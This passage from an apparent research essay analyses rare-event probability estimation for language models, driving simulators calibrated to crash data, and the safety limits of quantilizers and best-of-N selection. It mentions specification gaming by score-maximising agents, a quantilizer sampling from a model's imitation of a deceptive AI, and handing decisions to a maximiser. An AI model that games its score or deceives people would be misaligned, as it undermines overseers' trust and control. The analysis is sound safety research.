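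Both methods fail if they never find a string that produces the target. Wu and Hilton therefore also tried activation extrapolation, which fits a distribution to the model's internal activations and estimates how much of it lies in the region that would produce the target. Their main version splits the final activation vector for each string into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real vectors into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Suppose the target requires both parts to be unusual, and each is unusual once in 10,000 strings. The real sample will contain six or seven unusual examples of each part, but almost certainly no string in which both are unusual. If the parts are independent, recombination still gives roughly the right probability of one in 100 million. A simpler version fits a normal curve to the gap between the target's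 score and the highest score.

Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p by

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1,

which depends only on the ratio. A tenfold underestimate costs 6.7 and a tenfold overestimate 1.4. The table gives the average loss over the eight distributions, where lower is better.

| Layers | Constant guess | Normal curve | Recombination | Token-wise sampling | Random walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
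| 1 | 2.49 | 2.36 | 1.70 | 1.37 | 1.55 |
| 2 | 2.59 | 2.50 | 2.09 | 1.70 | 1.65 |
| 4 | 2.62 | 2.48 | 2.16 | 1.92 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling performed best, and the random walk did best on the larger models, where tokens interact more. On a second measure, squared error in the logarithm, the random walk's estimates for the four-layer model were useful but far from precise, typically off by a factor of about five, compared with 14 for a constant guess.

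Wu and Hilton still see promise in activation methods, because some rare outputs are easier to estimate than to find. For example, nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output of the cryptographic function SHA-256, but it is easy to estimate the output's probability by treating the function as random.

### Zeros and a different winner

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found a weakness in this comparison. Importance sampling often returned an estimate of exactly zero, which makes the loss infinite. Wu and Hilton avoided infinite losses by adjusting each method's estimates with a fitted curve, but fitting the curve required the true probabilities of other tokens, which nobody would have in practice.

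Parulekar and Liu's replacement loss is

q^(α−2) · ∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, integrated from q to p,

where q is now the true probability and p the estimate. The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when p is zero. At α = 1.5, overestimates and underestimates by the same factor cost about the same, while a higher α penalises underestimates more. With α = 2 and ε = 0, it is Wu and Hilton's loss.

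They also introduced an activation method based on adaptive multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with 2,000 activation vectors from ordinary inputs and ranks them by how close the target token is to being the model's top choice. It keeps the top 40%, copies them until there are 2,000 again, and moves each copy through 900 small random steps, rejecting any step that would take it below the cutoff. It repeats this with higher cutoffs until the target becomes the top choice. The estimate is the product of the shares that survived each round. An event with a probability of one in a billion takes about 23 rounds, since 0.4²³ is roughly 10⁻⁹.

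At α = 1.5, the average losses were as follows.

| Layers | Token-wise sampling | Random walk | Recombination | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 225 | 456 | 67 | 17 |
| 2 | 443 | 453 | 54 | 51 |
| 4 | 707 | 380 | 47 | 28 |

Importance sampling fell from first to last, mainly because of how the loss treats zeros. With the ε used here, if a token's true probability is one in ten million, an estimate of zero gives a loss of about 330, while a tenfold error gives a loss of about 3. A user who got a zero could report one in ten million instead and avoid most of the penalty. Parulekar and Liu also corrected a bug in the public code for recombination that had caused earlier results to understate the method's accuracy.

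The choice between the two activation methods depends on whether overestimates or underestimates matter more. Recombination tends to overestimate, so it beat splitting at α = 2, where underestimates are penalised more heavily. Splitting's advantage at α = 1.5 became less consistent after Parulekar and Liu removed tokens that appeared fewer than 20 times in the reference samples. A token with a true probability of one in a billion should appear about four times in 4.3 billion samples, so its reference value has a relative standard error of 48%.

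Repeating an estimate did not reveal its error. In a test that included some deliberately hard cases, five runs of splitting on the same token usually agreed closely, but the typical error across tokens ranged from a factor of 5 to more than 1,000, depending on the model and the type of string. Much of this error probably comes from the assumed distribution of activations. For random hexadecimal strings, the share of estimates that were at least 1,000 times too low was 8% with the heavy-tailed distribution that Parulekar and Liu chose and 92% with a normal distribution.

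Splitting also takes a lot of computation. By the paper's operation counts, using it to estimate the probabilities of 256 tokens takes about half as much computation as drawing the 4.3 billion samples that gave the reference values for all 256. Splitting would compare better with sampling on rarer events, but nobody has tested it on those or on large models.

#### Whole answers

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies importance sampling to whole answers. As Parulekar and Liu describe it, the method alters a model's activations to make harmful answers common, samples from the altered model, and reweights the answers to estimate their probability under the original model.

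Researchers could measure the probability of rare skilled answers similarly, by giving a base model a hint that makes it likely to use a particular idea. They would then weight each answer by its probability without the hint divided by its probability with it. Long answers would be a problem because their weights can vary enormously. If the logarithms of the weights are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 nats, 10,000 samples carry about as much information as one equally weighted sample.

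### Forecasting from the highest probabilities

A developer may also want to know what a model will do on prompts that nobody has tried. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic and other institutions, measure each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the model shows a given behaviour in response to it. They do this for a few hundred prompts and use the results to forecast the highest elicitation probability among tens of thousands of prompts.

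Let L(n) be the negative logarithm of the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. The forecast assumes that, for large n,

L(n) = C · n^(−k),

where C and k are constants estimated from the ten highest probabilities in the test set. Suppose L is 16 nats for the top prompt in 100, a probability of about one in nine million, and 8 nats for the top prompt in 1,000, or one in 3,000. L has halved, so the forecast halves it again for each further tenfold increase. The top prompt in 10,000 should have a probability of 1.8%, and the top one in 100,000 should have 13.5%.

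Extreme-value theory partly supports the formula. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of a large sample's maximum tends towards one of three families, and the formula follows if that family is the Gumbel and the score is −ln L. But the theory doesn't guarantee that the Gumbel applies here, or that the top ten prompts in a small test are far enough into the tail for the formula to hold. If one prompt in 50,000 triggers the behaviour by a completely different mechanism, a test of 1,000 prompts has only a 2% chance of including such a prompt, and the other prompts may show no sign of it.

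Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used up to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. A simpler method that fitted a normal curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk much more often.

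These tests drew the later prompts from the same distribution as the earlier ones, which would not hold if users adapted their prompts to the model. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* gives a formula that needs no assumption about the shape of the tail. If 1% of test prompts exceed some risk threshold, the chance that at least one of 500 new prompts will exceed it is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%. On its own, the formula gives zero for any threshold that no test prompt exceeded.

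### Comparing simulated drivers with crash records

All these methods could measure a model's probabilities perfectly even if those probabilities were far from the frequencies of human behaviour. To compare the two, researchers need human frequencies from outside the model, and driving is one field that has them. Police record crashes, so researchers can check whether a model that imitates human drivers crashes about as often as people do.

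In *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer on recorded traffic at a busy two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Every 0.4 seconds, it predicted a normal distribution for each vehicle's next position. The simulated traffic looked realistic in ordinary conditions, but the vehicles crashed far too often.

A tiny error per step is enough to make an imitator crash far more often than people do. People crashed at the roundabout 0.000121 times per kilometre. At 10 metres per second, a kilometre takes 250 steps, so their chance of crashing was about one in two million per step. An imitator that added a one in 100,000 chance of steering into another car at each step would crash about 20 times as often as people, but its log loss would rise by only about 0.00001 nats per step.

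Yan and colleagues corrected the problem with a second network that moves vehicles apart when the imitator predicts a collision. This reduced the error in the crash rate by several orders of magnitude. To keep some crashes, the simulator lets a predicted collision happen with a certain probability, which the researchers tuned by repeating

new probability = old probability × recorded crash rate / simulated crash rate.

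The researchers then set a separate probability for each type of crash. The final simulated crash rate was 0.000125 per kilometre, very close to the recorded rate, but this shows only that the tuning worked. The close match in the severity of crashes and the timing of near misses is better evidence, because the researchers did not tune the simulator to those figures.

Later work has also relied on outside records. The simulator in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) starts with rule-based drivers designed never to crash, then adds human errors at rates calibrated to Michigan crash data. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) explains that this calibration assumes crashes are proportional to errors. For example, if the simulation produces half the recorded number of crashes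 from failing to yield, doubling the rate of that error should make the two numbers match.

*Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) shows that learned driver models still estimate crash frequency badly without such corrections. Their simulated crash frequency was sometimes zero and sometimes many orders of magnitude above the human rate. But the learned model entered and left dangerous situations in a fairly human way, so the researchers could predict real crash rates better by extrapolating from its near misses than by counting its crashes.

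Another option is to train directly on the extremes. In *On Learning the Tail Quantiles of Driving Behavior Distributions*, Tee, De Candido and colleagues (2023) trained imitators to predict quantiles of drivers' acceleration, such as a level of braking that drivers exceed only rarely. Anyone with enough driving records can check such a prediction by counting how often drivers brake harder than the predicted level.

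Most crashes are mistakes, so these results are not direct evidence about rare skilled acts. But avoiding a crash at the last moment takes skill, and an imitator that underestimates how reliably people do this will crash too often. Researchers can use a recorded crash rate to correct the imitator's overall rate, but not to find which dangerous situations it models inaccurately.

### A pooled-count test for skilled acts

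Game records can supply frequencies for brilliant moves if researchers pool many positions. They would start with human games that the imitator did not train on, preferably from the same period and population as its training data. For every legal move in every position, they would record the probability the imitator gave it and whether the player chose it.

They would then group the moves by predicted probability, for example from 0.00003 to 0.0001 and from 0.0001 to 0.0003. Within each group, they would separate the moves that a deep engine search rates as clearly best from those it rates as bad. They must make this separation without looking at which moves the players chose. If they instead collected brilliant moves that people had played and looked up their predicted probabilities, the imitator would seem to underestimate how often such moves are played, even if it were perfectly calibrated.

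The expected count in each group is the sum of the predicted probabilities. If the imitator is calibrated and the decisions are independent, the observed count approximately follows a Poisson distribution, the usual one for counts of rare events. The table shows what different observed counts would mean when the model predicts that people will play ten of the moves in a group.

| Moves played | Human frequency divided by model's probability (95% interval) |
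|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.48 to 1.8 |
| 30 | 2.0 to 4.3 |
| 100 | 8.1 to 12 |

Even an expected count of ten can therefore be enough to detect a threefold underestimate, but it is too small to distinguish a perfect model from one that is wrong by a factor of 1.5.

The three views predict different results. If likelihood training gets rare skilled acts about right, the ratio should be close to one for both the engine's best moves and the bad ones. If imitators miss what experts calculate, people should play the best moves more often than predicted and the natural-looking mistakes less often. Those mistakes will mostly be in groups with higher probabilities. For a pessimistic imitator, the ratio should be at least one in every group, because its probabilities are meant to be lower bounds.

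Real decisions are not fully independent, because the same player may repeat a prepared move in many games, and a few players may supply much of the data, as in Carlson's tests. Researchers can allow for this by resampling whole players instead of single moves and checking how much the ratio varies. They should also choose the groups in advance, because about one in 20 calibrated groups will fall outside its 95% interval by chance.

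Errors that cancel out could still produce a ratio of one, so researchers would want to divide the groups further, for example by how deep the engine had to search before it preferred the move. Each division leaves fewer expected moves per group and widens the intervals.

The same test could work for language models if many people had solved the same problems. Suppose researchers had 5,000 students' solutions to each of 20 competition problems, and chose one unusual but valid approach to each problem in advance. If a base model used each approach with probability 0.0001, and students used them at the same rate, about ten of the 100,000 student solutions would be expected to use the chosen approaches. The researchers would need a consistent way to decide when two solutions use the same idea, and either importance sampling or a very large number of ordinary samples to measure the model's probabilities.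 Errors in the estimated probabilities would add to the uncertainty in the counts. If those estimates were typically wrong by a factor of five, as in Wu and Hilton's best results on the four-layer model, measurement error alone could explain a threefold difference between the model and the students.

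## How much error quantilizers and best-of-N selection can tolerate

A fivefold error in a rare act's probability would hardly matter for predicting the next move in a chess game. It matters more for quantilizers and best-of-N selection, because they can multiply a small probability, and any error in it, by a hundred or more.

### The quantilizer's guarantee

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed quantilizers in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an agent that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. If the agent maximised profit, it might choose a plan that causes one. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 instead picks at random from the most profitable 1% of a base distribution, such as the plans human traders would make, with each plan weighted by how likely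 the traders are to make it.

If p(a) is the base probability of act a, a quantilizer assigns probability p(a)/q to an act wholly within the top fraction q, zero to an act wholly below the cutoff, and the remaining probability to an act that straddles it. For example, if people choose A, B and C with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the score ranks them in that order, a quantilizer with q = 0.2 picks A half the time and B half the time.

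No act's probability ever exceeds p(a)/q. Let c(a) be the harm that an act does and the score ignores, with c(a) never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all acts gives

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) Σ p(a) c(a),

which is 1/q times the expected harm under the base distribution. The proof uses nothing about the score, so the limit holds even if the score happens to favour the most harmful acts.

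Taylor also proved that no other rule does better under this limit. To satisfy the limit for every possible pattern of harm, a rule must keep each act's probability at or below p(a)/q, because all the harm might lie in the one act that exceeded this cap. A quantilizer gets the highest expected score under the cap by giving the best-scoring acts as much probability as the cap allows until the total reaches one.

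A smaller q raises the average score but also raises the limit on expected harm. If the base distribution's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and its expected hidden harm is k, the top fraction q has an average score of 1 − q/2 and an expected harm of at most k/q. The guaranteed result after subtracting harm is therefore 1 − q/2 − k/q. With k = 0.01, the best choice is q = 0.14, which guarantees 0.86, compared with 0.49 for sampling from the base distribution. At q = 0.01, the guarantee falls to about zero. Ryan Carey writes in *When to use quantilization* that the method works best when there is a "sweet spot" of acts that are fairly common but much better than average.

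### When a model supplies the base distribution

In practice, the base distribution would come from an imitation model. If the model's probability m(a) of each harmful act is at most r times the human probability, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most r/q times the human level. In the last example, a tenfold overestimate would raise k from 0.01 to 0.1. A developer who still used q = 0.14 would then have a guarantee of only 0.22, while sampling directly from the flawed model would guarantee 0.40.

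For rarer acts, errors this large are hard to notice. Let q be 0.01, and let one person in a million take some harmful act in a given situation. With the right base distribution, the quantilizer would take it with probability at most 0.0001. If the model gives it a probability of one in 10,000, the limit becomes 0.01, and the quantilizer reaches that limit if the act scores highly. Over 1,000 such decisions, the chance of at least one harmful act rises from about 10% to nearly 100%. The extra log loss is

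0.000001 × ln(0.01) + 0.999999 × ln(0.999999 / 0.9999) ≈ 0.000094 nats.

In about 32,000 comparable decisions, the model would predict about three harmful acts and there would probably be none, which would provide three nats of evidence against the model's figure. But showing with 95% confidence that the true probability is as low as one in a million takes about three million decisions without an occurrence. A developer who wanted to rely on the limit of 0.0001 would need that much data for this act alone.

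For acts that people never take, no finite r exists, so the limit must apply to ε, the total probability the model gives them. If these acts score highly, they make up a share ε/q of the quantilizer's choices, or all of them once ε reaches q. When ε and q are both 1%, the quantilizer chooses only acts that no person would take, although the model's log loss is only 0.01 nats too high. Keeping such acts to 1% of choices at q = 0.01 requires ε to be at most 0.0001. Log loss could guarantee this only if the model were within about 0.0001 nats of the human distribution. Jacob and colleagues lowered a chess imitator's log loss by 0.022 nats per move by adding a short search, so the original imitator was at least 0.022 nats from the human distribution, or at least 200 times that limit.

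Underestimating the probability of a skilled act makes both methods less useful. If experts take the act with probability 0.001 and the model says 0.00001, best-of-N needs about 100,000 draws to find it instead of 1,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would choose it 0.1% of the time instead of 10%, assuming it scores near the top. This error adds 0.0036 nats to the log loss, 38 times as much as the error on the harmful act, because the skilled act is 1,000 times as common. Training therefore puts more pressure on the model to correct this error than to correct the one that reduces safety.

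### Best-of-N as a safety measure

Best-of-N selection has a similar guarantee. It can choose an act only if that act is among the N samples, which happens with probability at most N × m(a). Best-of-N therefore makes an act at most N times as likely, the same bound as for a quantilizer with q = 1/N.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes the selection more exactly. Suppose the model's possible responses are ranked by score, with u running from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. Best-of-N multiplies the probability of a response at rank u by N u^(N−1), which reaches N only at the top. Best-of-100 picks from the top 1% of responses 63% of the time, while a quantilizer with q = 0.01 always does. The quantilizer achieves a slightly higher expected score under the same limit on harm, as Taylor's theorem implies, but best-of-N is simpler to run because it doesn't require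 estimating the cutoff.

When N is fixed, a model that underestimates the probability of skilled acts is less useful, and one that overestimates the probability of harmful acts is less safe. If developers instead keep sampling until they find the skilled act, underestimating its probability also reduces safety, because the extra draws give the harmful act more chances to appear. The table uses the same two acts and sets N to the average number of draws needed to find the skilled one.

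| Error in the model | Skilled act | Harmful act | N | Limit on harmful act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| Harmful act too likely | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Skilled act too unlikely | 0.00001 | 0.000001 | 100,000 | 0.1 |
| Both | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 100,000 | None |

If a model underestimates the probability of the skilled act by a factor of a hundred, and the developer draws enough extra samples to compensate, the result is as dangerous as overestimating the probability of the harmful act by the same factor. If the model makes both errors, the harmful act will almost certainly be among the candidates, and safety will depend entirely on whether the score rejects it.

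### Errors in the score

The guarantees hold even for the worst possible score. With a real score, the result depends on how common very large errors are. Gui and colleagues analyse this for a score equal to true quality plus an independent error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, very large ones are so rare that a very high score is still good evidence of quality, and increasing N keeps helping. If the errors are heavy-tailed, an extreme score stops being evidence of quality as N grows, and the winner is no better on average than a random sample. With Laplace errors, which lie in between, the winner's quality levels off. Even normal errors can make the winner worse than a random sample if they are largest for the worst responses.

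They then examined 13 learned reward models on five tasks, using public sets of 32 responses per prompt. In six of the 65 model-task pairs, all on the same set of programming problems, the top-scoring eighth of responses was correct less often than the average response. On those problems, choosing the program that InternLM2-7B scored highest out of 32 gave a correct program 17 percentage points less often than choosing one at random. Across the six pairs, capping N using half the data raised accuracy on the other half by about nine points. Ordinary ranking accuracy predicted where a cap would help about as well as the new statistic did, so a developer could have noticed the problem from standard tests.

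Such tests can't show what would happen at much larger N. Gui and colleagues prove that if two scores differ only in how good their top fraction δ of responses is, the expected quality of the response selected differs by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^N, on a scale from 0 to 1. When δ is 0.0001, this bound is 0.003 at N = 32 but 0.63 at N = 10,000. Drawing enough samples to find a rare skilled act therefore also makes rare errors in the score more likely to affect which response is chosen.

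Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, connect the score's errors to coverage. They measure the score by its mean squared error ε² over the base model's responses. In that average, a completely wrong score for a response with probability 0.00001 counts for only 0.00001. They prove that for any selection method there are cases in which its expected quality falls short of a better policy's by at least

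¼ √(C ε²),

where C is the better policy's average ratio of its own probabilities to the base model's. For a policy that always takes one skilled act, C is 1/m(a). If the score's typical error is 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, the shortfall is at least 0.04 when the model gives the act its correct probability of 0.001, and at least 0.40 when the model gives it 0.00001. Extra draws can't remove this loss, because the score may simply be wrong about the act. This is a worst case, and a score based on exact rules, such as a proof checker, would avoid it.

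In their experiments on grade-school mathematics problems, accuracy under best-of-N first rose and then fell as N grew. Accuracy did not fall under their method, InferenceTimePessimism, which limits how far the selected distribution can move from the base model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also proposes using pessimism to improve best-of-N when the learned reward poorly approximates the true reward.

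A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* suggested the cruder precaution of sampling from the 85th to the 95th percentile instead of the top tenth. This still caps each act's probability at ten times the model's estimate, and it avoids the highest scores, where errors may be most common. However, the agent would also never choose a brilliant act that the score had correctly ranked first.

### Between KL penalties and quantilizers

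A KL penalty and a quantilizer are two ends of a family of limits based on Rényi divergence. For an agent's distribution π and a model's distribution m, this is

D_α(π‖m) = (1/(α − 1)) · ln Σ π(a) [π(a)/m(a)]^(α−1).

The Rényi divergence D_α becomes the KL divergence as α approaches 1. At α = 2 it depends on the chi-squared divergence, which Huang and colleagues use. As α grows without limit, it becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio π(a)/m(a), so limiting it to ln(1/q) caps that ratio at 1/q, as a quantilizer does. An agent can maximise its expected score minus a multiple of D_α, where α determines how strongly the penalty discourages large increases in the probability of any one act.

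The choice matters a lot for rare harmful acts. The table shows how often an agent could take one in each case with a divergence limit of 4.6 nats (ln 100).

| Measure | Model gives 0.000001 | Model gives 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence (α → 1) | 38% | 57% |
| Rényi divergence, α = 2 | 1% | 10% |
| Quantilizer's cap (α → ∞) | 0.01% | 1% |

The protection from the KL limit changes least when the model overestimates the act's probability, but only because that protection is already so weak. Even with the quantilizer's cap, protection weakens in direct proportion to the model's error.

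A strict cap also makes it hard to recover from an imitator's missing skills. For example, a person and an AI system might both be able to solve Sudoku puzzles, but by different methods. An imitator that can't reproduce the person's reasoning will nearly always fill in the grid wrongly, and a quantilizer built on it will rarely solve the puzzle unless q is tiny. An agent with a KL penalty can learn to solve it, but nothing ensures that it will do so in a human way. If imitators misjudge what experts find by calculation, designers will often have to choose between the two methods, because the cap, which is the stronger safety limit, also limits the probability of the actions that the imitator has underestimated.

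### Long tasks

Taylor's guarantee covers a single choice, and according to MIRI's announcement, ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If an agent quantilizes each of T decisions separately, some sequences can become (1/q)^T times as likely as under the base distribution. For ten decisions at q = 0.01, that factor is 10²⁰.

The factor stays at 1/q if the harms of separate decisions add up, but harm can also come from a pattern of decisions. For example, a trading agent might buy or sell one share each minute, where the base distribution gives each option a probability of one half. If another computer recorded the trades as ones and zeros and ran the result as a program, the agent could write dangerous software without ever making a trade more than twice as likely as it is under the base distribution.

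Ranking complete plans instead of single steps restores the factor of 1/q, but the model's errors then multiply across the plan. If a language model overestimates the probability of each token in a harmful 1,000-token text by 1%, it overestimates the probability of the whole text by a factor of about 21,000. Underestimating each token's probability by 1% in a skilled text of the same length makes the whole text's probability about 23,000 times too low. The r in the guarantee can therefore be very large even when the model predicts each token very well.

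### Quantilizers in experiments

In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) tested quantilizers on three simple control tasks and games in which the agent's score differed from the designer's real goal. In the first, a car had to reach a finish line but scored for being far to the right. The second rewarded a simulated hopping robot for leaning forward instead of moving forward. The third was a pinball game in which players could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer did not want. In each case, an agent trained to maximise the score exploited the flaw and did badly on the real goal.

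Carey built the quantilizers by ranking recorded human episodes by score and training an imitator on the top fraction. In all three tasks, the quantilizers did better on the real goal than the maximising agents. They mostly did no better than an imitator trained on all the episodes, except in the hopping robot task, where a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better. In the pinball game, the only task to which the theoretical guarantee applied, quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation.

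Small datasets may explain some of this. A fraction of 0.01 leaves about 38 of the robot's 3,835 episodes, but only nine of the car's 901 and four of the pinball game's 380. As Carey points out, the networks also only approximate the quantilizer in the theorem. The experiments are evidence that imitation helps against a flawed score, but they provide little evidence about rare acts.

Carey's method selects the best decisions before the model learns from them, so selection doesn't multiply the model's errors. But the smaller training set can increase those errors by the same factor. If an act never appears in 10,000 comparable decisions, the simple Bayesian imitator from the earlier example gives it a probability of about 0.01%, which a quantilizer with q = 0.01 can raise to 1%. If the same imitator learns only from the best 100 of those decisions, its own estimate is about 1%.

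### Whose behaviour to copy

A perfectly accurate base distribution can still be a bad choice. Taylor's guarantee assumes that the score leaves out harms but no important benefits. People may do something valuable that lowers their score, such as stopping to check for danger, and a quantilizer will tend to discard it. Carey proves that if the hidden effects of an act can be arbitrarily good or bad, only exact imitation of the demonstrations gives any guarantee. Developers could correct the score when they noticed a benefit disappearing, but only for benefits they know about.

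Ordinary behaviour may also have a large expected harm that an equally large expected benefit offsets. A limit of 100 times that harm then gives no protection, because the quantilizer may keep the harm without the benefit.

An excellent predictor of one trusted person also leaves almost nothing to select from. If a model of Lee Sedol gave move 78 a probability of 99.9%, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would play that move at least 90% of the time, however the moves were scored. The remaining 0.1% would consist of his possible slips and the model's errors, and selection could make these moves 100 times as likely.

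Defenders reply that people often fail to choose a good plan only because they didn't think of it. A model could predict what the person would do in slightly different circumstances, such as a warmer room or a different order of options, and pool the results. Some of these changes would make decisions worse, since the temperature of a room is relevant to whether to wear a jacket. The predictions would also be hard to check, because the altered situations never happened.

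One alternative is a language model trained on many people's writing. Adam Jermyn considers this in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, using a prompt that asks for a good person's plan for accomplishing some task. A single sample will usually describe something an ordinary good person might do. With many samples, the best plan may come from the model's imitation of a biologist more capable than any alive, or of a deceptive AI system pretending to be one. Jermyn concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful, and that gaining the extra power takes many samples. Even 100,000 samples provide only about 17 bits of selection.

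One commenter replied that quantilizers were meant to be safer than systems not based on imitation, on tasks where the training distribution is safe and moderate selection is enough. They were not meant to make imitation models safer. This defence is fair, but it leaves few uses for the method if the model gives skilled acts very low probability. The commenter thought unsafe training data was a bigger weakness than selection, and better calibration would not fix that. People write stories about deceptive AI systems, so an accurate model of human text should sometimes produce such stories.

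Another commenter argued that the guarantee fails unless each act's hidden harm has a maximum. Taylor's proof requires only that the expected harm be finite, but the practical worry is justified. An act with a probability of one in a billion and a harm of a billion adds as much to the expected harm as a certain loss of 1, and nobody can measure a model's or a population's probabilities that precisely for every such act.

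Prompting also weakens the guarantee. Carey later observed that a prompted language model is like a quantilizer whose q is the probability that a human would write the prompt. A 20-token prompt with an average log loss of 3 nats per token has a probability of about 10⁻²⁶, so Taylor's theorem limits expected harm only to about 10²⁶ times that of unprompted human text, which is far too loose to be useful. The prompted model may still be safe, but the theorem gives no reason to think so.

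*Embedded Agency* (2019) questions where a trusted distribution would come from and how anyone would estimate its expected error. It also warns that lowering q can seem to improve performance while the risk rises, until the system fails, perhaps suddenly. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) leaves open when an agent could adjust a similar threshold for itself. If the model gives an act a probability of 0.0001, a quantilizer could take it at most 0.1% of the time at q = 0.1 and 1% of the time at q = 0.01, but every time at q = 0.0001. A developer who saw only good results at the first two settings would therefore have little warning about the act.

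*Embedded Agency* adds that a quantilizer has no special reason to build other quantilizers when it designs a successor. MIRI answers that a quantilizer will avoid handing its decisions to a maximiser if doing so is very unlikely under the base distribution. However, people already build software that maximises scores, so a model trained on what programmers do may assign a fairly high probability to handing decisions to a maximiser.
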